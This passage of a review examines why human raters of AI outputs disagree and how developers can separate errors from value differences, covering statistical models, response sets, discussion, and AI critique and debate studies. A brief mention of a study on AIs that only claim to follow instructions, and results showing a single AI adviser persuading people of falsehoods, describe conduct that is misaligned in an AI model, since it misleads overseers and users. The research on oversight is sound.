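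The researchers think the groups did not differ systematically in how they rated offensiveness. They noticed that some raters objected to an encouraging remark because it contained vulgar language, while others might excuse an unkind remark because it was sarcastic. Raters may well have split over swearing and sarcasm in ways that had little to do with gender or age. NUTMEG must be given each rater's group in advance, and it can't detect a split that cuts across those groups. It also allows only one right answer within each group, so a young woman who disagrees with most young women for good reasons still looks like a spammer.

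Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could form the groups from raters' past answers instead, but did not test this. Other researchers train models that predict each rater's answers separately, without groups.

### Dividing disagreement into its sources

Before choosing any of these models, a developer would like to know whether to assume one right answer or several. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical framework for this question. The framework draws on survey research and psychology, which treat an observed answer as a true value plus various kinds of error.

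Their framework separates four sources of variation. Some items are hard for everyone. Some raters are consistently stricter or less accurate than others. The same rater may answer differently on another occasion because they are tired or distracted. Finally, some pairs of raters may understand each other's judgements better than one would expect from each rater's strictness or accuracy.

To allow for individual truths, Chew and colleagues write the truth for rater *i* on item *j* as

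μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where μ_j is the shared interpretation and δ_ij is the rater's stable departure from it. If every δ_ij is zero, there is one truth for everybody.

The diagnostic needs raters to judge one another's answers. It estimates how much the chance that one rater accepts another's label depends on the item, who gave the label, who is judging it, and the pairing of the two people. If the chance depends mostly on the item, the raters probably share one truth and find some items confusing. If it depends mostly on who gave the label and on the pairing, it is more plausible that the right answer differs between raters.

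Chew and colleagues applied this to VariErr, a dataset in which four people labelled the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 500 pairs, and later judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. The table shows the variances on the model's logistic scale.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 |
| Person who gave the label | 0.02 |
| Person judging the label | 1.16 |
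| Pairing of the two | 0.23 |

They conclude that individual truths describe these data better, although raters accepted about 90% of the labels. That is hard to reconcile with their own rule, because the item accounted for about four times as much variance as the pairing, and who gave the label made almost no difference. The largest variance reflects only how willing different people were to accept labels, whoever had given them.

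The variance for the pairing is also hard to interpret. In four of the 16 pairings, a person judged their own labels. People tend to agree with themselves, so part of the 0.23 may come from that and not from sympathy between different raters.

Chew and colleagues also compared two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between raters. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected it, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between raters. The researchers see the second result as support for individual truths. But with only four raters, one unusual person can have a large effect, so the result could also mean that one of them was more careless at first or more self-critical later.

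The paper's most useful advice may be to have all raters judge the same items, repeat some items, and record relevant facts about the raters. Doing so would make it much easier to separate the four sources.

### Camps of error

All of these methods can find structure in the ratings, but raters in the same camp don't necessarily share values. Suppose the ten raters judge 100 proofs instead of 100 jokes. They all accept the same 30 and reject the same 30. Six novices accept the other 40 because the steps look familiar, and four specialists reject them because they have found a flaw in each.

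The pattern of votes is exactly the same as for the jokes, so the models give the same results. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that the specialists wrongly reject 57% of the correct proofs. A model with two consensuses would score all ten raters as fully competent, which hides the novices' errors on 40 proofs. NUTMEG would do the same if the developer specified which raters were specialists.

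Both camps can also be wrong. Some raters may prefer the longer answer, while others prefer the one with more citations. Each camp would be self-consistent and keep the same members across thousands of items, even though neither was judging correctness.

Chew and colleagues give one example of rater error and one of a difference in interpretation. In the first, two raters repeatedly disagree about whether a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures, because only one of them has medical expertise. In the second, two raters repeatedly disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. In both cases, a spreadsheet would show two raters consistently giving opposite answers. The researchers acknowledge that a shared shortcut, or a division between specialists and novices, can produce the pattern that their diagnostic looks for.

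The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ratings. The developer can mix in items with known answers, such as proofs with a deliberate flaw. The flaws have to resemble those in the disputed proofs, since both camps may catch the obvious ones. If the specialists find nine out of ten and the novices find one, the disagreement is mostly due to a difference in competence. For the jokes, the developer can ask a factual question, such as whom the joke is about. If the camps also disagree about that, some raters have probably misunderstood the joke.

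Another approach is to change the feature that a camp seems to rely on. For example, the developer can pad an answer without changing its content, then show it to raters who haven't seen the original. If approval rises in only one camp, that camp is responding to length. This test works even when nobody knows which answer is right, but it can only detect shortcuts that the developer has thought of.

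*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* uses raters' predictions of how other people will answer, in addition to their own answers. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may expect others to say Philadelphia, while people who think it's Philadelphia have less reason to expect anyone to say Harrisburg. If the four specialists can predict the novices' answers but the novices are surprised by the specialists' answers, the specialists may know something that the novices don't. This is only suggestive, because people who hold an unpopular moral view also learn to predict what the majority will say.

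Developers can ask raters for their reasons, or see whether the camps move closer together when they get more time, tools or expert help. An easier first step is to find out what predicts which camp a rater is in. A separate skill test might predict it, or a questionnaire about priorities, such as how much weight to give free expression. Often both will, because training changes what people care about as well as what they know. In that case, the developer can compare raters with similar test scores. If they still divide according to their priorities, the skill the test measures can't explain that part of the disagreement.

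## Clarifying the question and asking for reasons

Raters can sometimes explain the reasons for a disagreement that are unclear from their ratings. Asking them costs much less than hiring specialists, and it may show that they were answering different questions. A developer should check for this first, because a test of competence or values is of little use until all the raters are judging the same thing.

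### Disagreement that the question creates

Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning and asks what to do with the body. The assistant replies with only an accurate list of options and prices. Six of ten raters call the reply helpful. The developer then replaces "helpful" with two narrower questions. All ten raters say that the reply contains the information the user needs, and nine say that it ignores the user's grief. The raters agree almost completely about the reply, but they split over whether it was helpful because some took the word to mean informative and others took it to mean considerate.

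The developer can then ask which of the two properties should count for more. Any disagreement over that is probably about values, and it is much easier to interpret than the original 6 to 4 split.

An easier check is to have each rater write one sentence saying what they took the criterion to mean, before they see anyone else's answer. If the definitions predict the votes, the disagreement probably comes from the criterion's wording.

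A developer can test for missing context in a similar way. Raters might split 6 to 4 over a reply that states the fatal dose of a painkiller because some imagine a nurse asking and others imagine a teenager in distress. The developer can write a version of the item for each user and give both to the raters. If the raters agree within each version, they originally disagreed only about who the user was. If they still split 6 to 4 on both, the disagreement has another cause. The new ratings don't cover cases where the assistant doesn't know who is asking, so the developer still has to decide how it should reply then.

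### Asking for every reasonable answer

Raters can also understand the question in the same way and think that more than one answer is reasonable. Most rating forms still require them to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It proposes asking raters to select every answer that could reasonably apply, and it calls the selected answers a response set.

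For the joke, a rater's response set can contain only "too cruel", only "acceptable", or both. Someone with both in their set still has to choose one on an ordinary form. If *f* is the chance that such a person chooses "too cruel", then

share voting "too cruel" = share with only "too cruel" + *f* × share with both.

Three very different panels of ten can therefore produce the same vote.

| | Only "too cruel" | Only "acceptable" | Both | Vote | Find "too cruel" reasonable | Find "acceptable" reasonable |
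|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm views | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 to 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Some see both sides | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone sees both sides | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 to 4 | 10 | 10 |

In the second panel, the four people who see both sides split evenly. In the third, six of the ten happen to pick "too cruel". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the votes determine the response sets only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form meets this condition once it has a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

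Their model divides a rating into stages. The rater first interprets the item and the question, arriving at a set of reasonable answers, and the form then forces a choice from that set. An extension of the model adds rater error to the forced choice. Suppose that interpretation and forced choice would produce 60 votes for "too cruel" and 40 for "acceptable", but one rater in ten clicks the opposite of what they meant. The expected vote is then 58 to 42. Those totals don't show how much of the split comes from each stage. Asking the same people for all the answers they find reasonable and also for a single choice can isolate the effect of the forced choice, while repeating items or having raters review their answers can catch some of the errors.

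Response sets don't separate values from competence. A rater who can't follow a proof might tick both "correct" and "incorrect", just as a rater who finds the joke a close call might tick both answers. The form therefore needs an "I can't tell" option, and its instructions should explain that ticking both means a careful person who understood the item could give either answer. On a question such as whether a proof is valid, "both" should be rare, and frequent use suggests that raters are confused or the criterion is vague.

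### Choosing the wrong model judge

The researchers are mainly concerned with developers who replace human raters with a language model. These developers usually choose a model by comparing its single answers with those of human raters. This can favour the wrong model if people and models choose differently between two answers they find reasonable.

Suppose a site wants to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading. Of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly fine, and 20 could reasonably be read either way. When human raters must pick a single answer, they call the last group "not toxic". Judge A does too, and it would still answer only "not toxic" if asked for every reasonable answer. Judge B calls those 20 comments "toxic" when it must pick one answer, and gives both answers when allowed to. If we compare single answers, A agrees with the humans on all 100 comments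 and B on 80. But A would make the right removal decision on only 80 comments, and B on all 100.

The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including rating text for relevance, factual accuracy and toxicity. They report that judges chosen with the usual validation performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with their own method.

That 31% is a maximum, and it depends on simulated human answers. The existing data contained only one answer per human rater, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the second panel above, two of the four people who voted "acceptable" also thought "too cruel" was reasonable, so β for "too cruel" is 0.5.

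The researchers could measure β directly for models by giving them both forms. In an August 2025 version of the paper, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models for the fluency of summaries. The researchers then tried a similar range of values for people. The experiment is good evidence that standard validation can go badly wrong if people and models differ in this way, but it can't show how often that happens, because nobody had asked the people for their response sets.

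Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding options that cover every case where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. Developers who already have single answers can collect both single answers and response sets on a small sample and use it to estimate the rest. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. This correction assumes that people resolve indeterminate cases in much the same way, which may not be true. For example, a strict rater might always label them "toxic" while a permissive one never does.

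If only single answers are available, the researchers suggest comparing the whole spread of votes with the spread of the model's answers, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ (human share for answer k) × log(human share for k / model share for k).

The measure is large when many people choose an answer that the model almost never gives. Swapping the human and model shares in the formula made it perform worse. Even the better version performed worse than response sets once β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Response sets may take raters more effort and so cost more. The framework does not cover continuous scales such as 1 to 100.

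### Letting raters withdraw their own labels

A response set records which answers a rater considers reasonable, but some of those answers may rest on a mistake. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find such mistakes by asking raters for their reasons. Chew and colleagues later analysed the variance in the study's data, known as VariErr.

Raters read two sentences and decided whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. The researchers chose 500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. In the first round, four raters gave each pair one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explained labels. Raters could also answer "I don't know", and did so 331 times.

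Each rater began the second round at least a month after finishing the first. The raters judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 verdicts. The explanations were anonymous, and the raters did not have to agree on a final answer.

In one pair, the first sentence was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents. Two others answered "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price. In the second round, the first rater withdrew that label, although two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for it.

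Raters upheld 1,712 (88.6%) of their own 1,933 explained labels and rejected or were unsure about the rest. Of the same labels, 1,601 passed peer review, meaning that at least two of the other three raters accepted the explanation. When several raters gave a pair the same label, Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted it as an error only if none of those raters upheld it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors.

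Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance measure for sets of labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that raters hadn't upheld when checking their own work. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead removed labels that failed peer review. Part of the second increase is automatic, because removing labels that most raters reject will usually leave them in closer agreement. The average number of distinct labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the self-check and to 1.28 after peer review, so some pairs still had more than one accepted answer.

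The withdrawn labels are good evidence of mistakes, because the raters themselves came to reject them. But counting only withdrawn labels as errors misses raters who can't see that they are wrong. Raters stood by 92 "neither" labels that most of their peers rejected. Some of these may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, while others may be errors the raters still didn't recognise. Asking those raters to defend their labels a third time probably wouldn't distinguish the two.

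### Can software find the errors?

The researchers also tested whether software could find the 129 errors without the raters' second look. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the 100 labels each method ranked most suspicious were real errors.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 |
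| Datamaps | 24 |
| Votes of 100 earlier crowd workers | 35 |
| First-round votes of the four raters | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 46 |
| Verdicts of the other raters | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and flags the ones that the model gives a low probability over the course of training. Metadata Archaeology uses similar information but also learns from examples of known errors. Both methods often flagged labels on pairs that had only one plausible answer. GPT-4 estimated how much sense each of the raters' explanations made, and its estimates identified nearly as many errors as the human verdicts did.

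GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might do better. But more than half of the labels in each method's top 100 were ones a rater still upheld. A developer who automatically deleted all 100 would have removed more legitimate variation than error.

Reading reasons also helped only a little. The peers' verdicts identified just five more errors in the top 100 than a count of the original votes did. Combining methods looked more promising. Ranking labels by the number of votes, with Datamaps used to break ties, gave an average precision (a measure of the quality of the whole ranking) of 50.4%, compared with 46.5% for the peers' verdicts. Both figures depend on treating the raters' second judgments as the truth.

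### Answers that only look incompatible

In the newspaper example, at least one label had to be wrong. But raters sometimes give different answers that are all correct, and a standard agreement coefficient counts these as disagreements too. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) found many such cases in a study of online comments.

Three raters for each of six languages read Reddit comments in their original threads. When a comment seemed toxic, they identified its main toxic implication and answered questions about it, such as whom it was about and whether it described a situation, a quality or a behaviour. On the English comments, kappa for five of these questions ranged from −0.15 to 0.50. Agreement this low would usually suggest that the labels were close to useless.

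The three raters then reviewed 47 English comments to correct their own errors and sort the remaining disagreements. All three had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once Schouten and colleagues counted corrected errors and compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

One comment blamed Turkey's president for abandoning secularism and mentioned people who saw an earthquake as God's punishment. One rater recorded the implication as harm to Muslim Turks, another as bad behaviour by the president, and the third as bad behaviour by his government. The comment supports all three readings, and the raters differed because they had to give one main implication on the form. The simplest remedy would be to let them record more than one.

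The researchers call most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that raters still preferred their own answer but accepted that the other answers rested on a valid reading. On each question, raters found another's interpretation fundamentally wrong in at most about 9% of cases, not counting a few cases with mixed causes.

The 72% is probably too high for the dataset as a whole. The raters had already agreed on the first four questions about each of the 47 comments, including whether the comment was toxic at all. The analysis also left out disagreements that followed from an earlier answer. People who review their own disagreements with colleagues also have a social reason to call the answers compatible. A fairer check would have outsiders sort the same answers without knowing who gave them.

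### What a change of mind can show

Suppose the developer asks the raters for their reasons, and one of the four who rejected the proof points out that its seventh step divides by a number that could be zero. The developer then shows this objection to the six who accepted the proof.

Three of them check the step and withdraw their approval. They had missed a fact they were able to recognise, so the disagreement came partly from slips or from the limits of what they could find unaided. Two say they can't tell whether the objection is right, which is direct evidence of a competence failure. The last replies that the second step already rules out zero. This reply can also be checked, and if it is correct, the objection fails and the three were wrong to withdraw their approval.

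Suppose the four raters who found the joke acceptable learn that it mocks a real person who died last week. Two of them hadn't known this and change their answer. The other two had recognised the person, accept that the death is recent, and still think an assistant may tell the joke. Their continued disagreement is much stronger evidence of a difference in values than the original votes were. The panel is now split 8 to 2, so half of the original dissent came from missing context.

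The same behaviour can mean something else when the question is factual. If a rater agrees that a step in the proof fails because it divides by zero but still marks the proof correct, a difference in values is unlikely to be the reason. The rater may think the gap is easy to repair and take "correct" to mean "essentially correct". The developer should ask separately whether every step is valid and whether the main idea works.

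Raters' reasons aren't always the real causes of their ratings. Someone who simply prefers long answers may sincerely describe them as "thorough". Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked people to explain their labels when they chose them, which is better than having a researcher guess the reasons later, but the explanations may still be inaccurate. To test an explanation, the developer can ask the rater which fact would change their answer, and later include a similar item in which that fact is true. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

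### Experiments with discussion

In VariErr, raters could read one another's reasons but couldn't reply to them. Other researchers have let raters argue and found that arguing can make them considerably more accurate when there is a right answer.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau and colleagues, 2016) had some crowd workers justify their answers to a difficult language task and asked others to reconsider after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. The method was designed for items that most people get wrong at first.

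*Cicero* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) let workers with different answers discuss them in real time, so each could respond to the other's reasoning. When workers had to identify which relationships between people and places a sentence states, discussion raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the MicroTalk method. On a task based on the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Codenames has many possible answers, but a worker who hears the right connection between a clue and a word can usually recognise it. An argument about a long proof may be much harder to assess, so gains of this size shouldn't be expected there.

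These studies measured accuracy, so they can't show what discussion does when no answer is correct. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann et al., 2018) compared an objective task, where crowd workers judged whether a text stated a particular relationship, with a subjective one, where they judged whether a text was sarcastic. Workers who disagreed could discuss the case and then revise their answers.

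Whether the raters settled a case depended on how much they had disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it. The effect of the discussion's length and quality makes discussion harder to use as a test, because raters who still disagree after two lines of chat may have different values or may not have reached the relevant fact. Before calling a disagreement irresolvable, the developer should read the discussion and check that each side has addressed the other's main point.

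*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tries to choose the right remedy for each item. A first round of ratings measures separately how ambiguous the item seems to individual raters and how far the raters differ from one another. The raters then get more context if the main problem is ambiguity, or deliberate if it is disagreement.

The researchers tested this on the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, added context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Deliberation reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other. This could happen if, for example, new context gives raters something else to disagree about.

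Deliberation had a smaller effect on toxicity ratings, as we would expect if more of that disagreement came from values, but two tasks aren't enough to establish this. Most of the measured disagreement remained in both tasks, so deliberation is better seen as a way to remove some causes of disagreement than as a way to reach consensus.

### Discussion and conformity

One objection is that raters may change their answers because they don't want to be the odd one out. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same plainly wrong answer, participants repeated it about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Participants went along with the group much less often when they could write their answers privately.

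People can influence each other's judgments without meeting face to face. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate facts such as population figures over several rounds. When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

The objection is serious for both running examples. If the four raters who rejected the proof give in to the six who accepted it, the developer loses the only warning of an error. If the four who would allow the joke give in, a real difference in values disappears from the record. In each case the panel becomes unanimous, so the discussion appears to have succeeded.

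The best way to preserve the original disagreement is for each rater to record an answer and a reason privately before seeing anyone else's. After the discussion, raters should also give their final answers privately, with no requirement to agree. If someone concedes in the discussion but then returns to their first answer, they probably conceded because of social pressure. But a changed private answer doesn't show that the rater had a good reason for changing it, since people can sincerely come to believe something because others do.

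VariErr's second round had several of these protections, and the raters also worked independently in different weeks. So the rater who withdrew the contradiction about newspaper prices couldn't have been deferring to the others' second-round verdicts, which mostly supported the contradiction anyway. But raters could see how many explanations backed each label, so a lone explanation still looked like a minority opinion. Showing only one explanation for each answer would hide how many people gave it.

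A developer with enough raters can measure conformity directly. Suppose 300 people who privately gave the minority answer on disputed items rate those items again. A hundred get no new information, a hundred see the vote counts, and a hundred see one argument for each side without the counts. If 12 people in the first group switch to the majority answer, that is ordinary inconsistency. If 25 switch in the second group, the 13 beyond that baseline probably responded to the vote counts, and if 40 switch in the third, the 28 beyond it probably responded to the arguments.

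Raters who come to agree after discussing an item may still be wrong, because a confident rater can talk others out of a correct answer. To check for this, the developer can include some items with reference answers and count the changes in each direction. If discussion changes 20 wrong answers to right ones and 5 right answers to wrong ones, it helps on balance, but one change in five is still a mistake. This check doesn't work for items without a right answer, so the developer should keep the private ratings from before the discussion as well as those from after it.

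## Testing whether better-equipped raters converge

Raters who discuss an item can only share what they already know. A more direct test of competence is to give them something they lacked, such as training, time or a tool, and see whether their answers move closer to each other and to a reference answer.

### Planting errors

Before helping the raters, a developer should find out how well they judge unaided. One way is to plant errors:

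1. Collect proofs that resemble the disputed one and that specialists have checked thoroughly.
2. Copy each proof and put one flaw in the copy, such as a reversed inequality or a missing case. A second specialist confirms that the flaw breaks the proof.
3. Show each rater either the sound or the flawed version, mixed in with ordinary work.
4. Compare how often the rater rejects flawed proofs with how often the rater rejects sound ones.

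The sound proofs matter because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates into one measure:

d′ = z(share of flawed proofs rejected) − z(share of sound proofs rejected).

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose rater A rejects 90% of flawed proofs and 50% of sound ones, while rater B rejects 50% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling the proofs apart, but A is stricter. Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra error caught is partly a question of values, so a difference in values can affect even ratings of proofs. A rater who can't tell the proofs apart has a d′ of 0, however strict they are.

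As with repeated items, a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a rater catches 18 of 20 flawed proofs, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from 70% to 97%.

Published tests of this kind on human raters of AI output seem to be rare. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judged from the text alone whether the AI had followed its instructions about how to work, followed them partly, or only claimed to follow them. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.13, and the majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses.

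The volunteers clearly couldn't do the task, which the paper's single author had designed to be difficult. But the result doesn't show that they shared an error. If ten people guess among three labels, more than half will pick the right one only about 8% of the time, so guessing would produce no correct majority on any of the 15 responses about 30% of the time. The volunteers might have done well with a log of what the AI had done.

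### Comparing novices, trained raters and experts

In a second design, novices, trained raters and experts rate the same items using the same instructions and form. The developer picks at random which novices to train, so that the trained group isn't just the more motivated one. Everyone works alone, and the reference answers come from a source other than the experts' votes. If inability to judge caused the original disagreement, both agreement and accuracy should rise with expertise.

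Suppose 60% of novices, 35% of trained raters and 5% of experts accept a disputed proof, and a checked reference answer shows that the proof is wrong. Then the novices disagreed mostly because many of them couldn't judge the proof. If about 60% of each group calls a joke too cruel, expertise makes little difference to that judgement.

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, is an early example of items suited to this design. Experts in the relevant field could answer many of the questions, but skilled people from other fields got most wrong even with web access. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks with this kind of expertise gap for oversight research, because experts can supply the reference answers while researchers test what helps non-experts.

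Expertise doesn't remove all disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers, trained human coders and language models that classified texts. The crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with each other, while the models came close to the coders' level. The crowd workers then labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. Two crowd labels were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the second group, and 10 points more likely to differ where the trained coders had split than where they were unanimous. The same texts tended to divide all three kinds of rater, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from the texts.

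Expert agreement also depends on the criterion. Two clinically trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) judged 60 examples of emotional support from AI on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse", although the interval for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64. Since the same raters judged all three qualities, a general lack of clinical skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

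For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements, using the same instructions as the crowd workers. The experts sometimes disagreed for good reasons, so the researchers did not treat expert labels as the truth. Instead, they measured how closely other raters agreed with the median expert rating and compared that with how closely the experts agreed with one another. This is sensible for empathy, but if the raters were judging a proof, any mistake the experts shared would be treated as correct.

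Training can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four authors rated critiques of planned behavioural experiments over several rounds. Between the third and fourth rounds, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for critiques of structural errors, and from 0.71 to 0.85 for critiques about missed opportunities. Telling whether the raters became better judges or learned to apply the same conventions would require items with known answers.

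### Giving the same raters more help

The third design keeps the raters the same and changes what they have to work with:

1. Each rater privately records an answer and a level of confidence.
2. The developer randomly assigns some raters a tool, a critique or a debate, and asks the others simply to look again.
3. Everyone answers a second time.
4. The developer compares the changes in the two groups, separately for items where the help was right and where it was wrong.

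A group that rates the same items again without help shows how many answers would have changed anyway. Researchers can also give the help to one group and withhold it from another drawn from the same pool. Each rater then answers only once, so nobody has an earlier answer to remember.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with fact-checking. Ten separate groups of crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different versions of its output, and the tenth worked without it. The researchers scored the workers' judgments against labels from more careful human raters.

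The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. When the assistant's own verdict was right, showing raters only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The search results and quotations therefore helped raters judge, but those who saw the full output were partly copying the assistant.

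Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers. Some of the earlier errors were probably due to inexperience, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. The quotations no longer helped these practised raters, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

Critiques are another form of help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether people who are worse than a model at a task can still judge its work. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model answered 46.1% correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who judged the AI's own critiques of the answers were right 56.3% of the time. The last gain was only about three points, and people still made many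 errors. In mathematics with a larger model, their average confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 over the stages, but rising confidence isn't a reliable measure of competence.

### Debates between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims before and after talking to one or two AI advisers with access to sources. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. The single-adviser figures below combine the paper's results for participants who initially agreed with the adviser and those who initially disagreed.

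| Help | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People moved towards the single adviser's answer whether or not it was correct. Of those who were right at first and then heard a wrong adviser argue against them, only 49.3% were still right afterwards. Someone without the reference answers would see the panel converge whether the adviser was right or wrong.

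After a debate, people with mainstream views were right 71.1% of the time and sceptics 69.0%. Both groups improved by about seven percentage points, despite their different outlooks. But most people took part in several of the 896 sessions, so the effective sample is smaller than that number.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people. It covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, proposed organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group with a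 single adviser.

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply a debate group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be significantly better than chance. A group that starts below 50% will also improve if a debate merely makes people switch at random. However, two other groups read the same kind of debate before deliberating. Across all three groups, the share choosing the true statement rose from about 48% to 59%. That 59% is clearly better than chance, although many people still chose the false statement.

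Combining independent votes after the debate worked best. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion among people after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. A developer who uses model raters would need to test them separately.

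### How to read the outcomes

The same test can end in several ways.

| After getting help, the raters | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Move to an answer that independent checks support | They couldn't judge the item before |
| Move to an answer that the checks show is wrong | The help persuaded them |
| Move together when nobody can check the answer | Learning, persuasion and imitation are all possible |
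| Stay divided and fail the factual checks | They still can't judge the item |
| Stay divided and pass the factual checks | They may hold different values |

Suppose the six people who accepted the proof get software that checks each step, and five then reject it. If a specialist confirms the flaw the software reported, those five had been unable to find it unaided. If the proof is sound and the software misread it, the software misled them into rejecting it.

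Raters may still split 6 to 4 even when they all know whom the joke mocks, what has happened to that person and who will hear it. The split suggests that their values differ but doesn't prove it, because they may disagree about a fact nobody thought to check, such as how much the joke would hurt the person.

If the raters converged on the joke, that would not show they had become more competent. An eloquent essay about cruelty might change four people's minds without correcting any mistake. Experts may also agree because their profession taught them the same priorities. If so, training novices to match them would teach those priorities along with the knowledge.

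### Does disagreement predict error?

If disagreement reliably marked the items that raters get wrong, a developer could pay experts to judge only the items with split votes. In theory, split votes should be wrong more often. Suppose five raters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, they make their errors independently, and yes and no are the correct answer equally often. A unanimous vote is then wrong about 0.1% of the time, a 4 to 1 majority 1.5%, and a 3 to 2 majority 20%. The relation is weaker when raters tend to make the same errors.

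Evidence from individual items is scarce, but the fact-checking study provides some. Jain and colleagues had their AI model judge each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the judgments matched that verdict, the model was wrong 39.5% of the time. The published totals imply that it was wrong on about 8% of the others. The correlation between low agreement and error is about 0.34.

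The model's disagreement with itself predicted human errors much less well. The human majority was wrong on 28.7% of the same 280 sentences and about 18% of the others, and the correlation was about 0.10. Nearly four-fifths of the human majority's errors were on sentences where the model mostly agreed with itself, so sending only the uncertain sentences to experts would have missed them. The figures don't show how well disagreement among the human raters would have predicted error.

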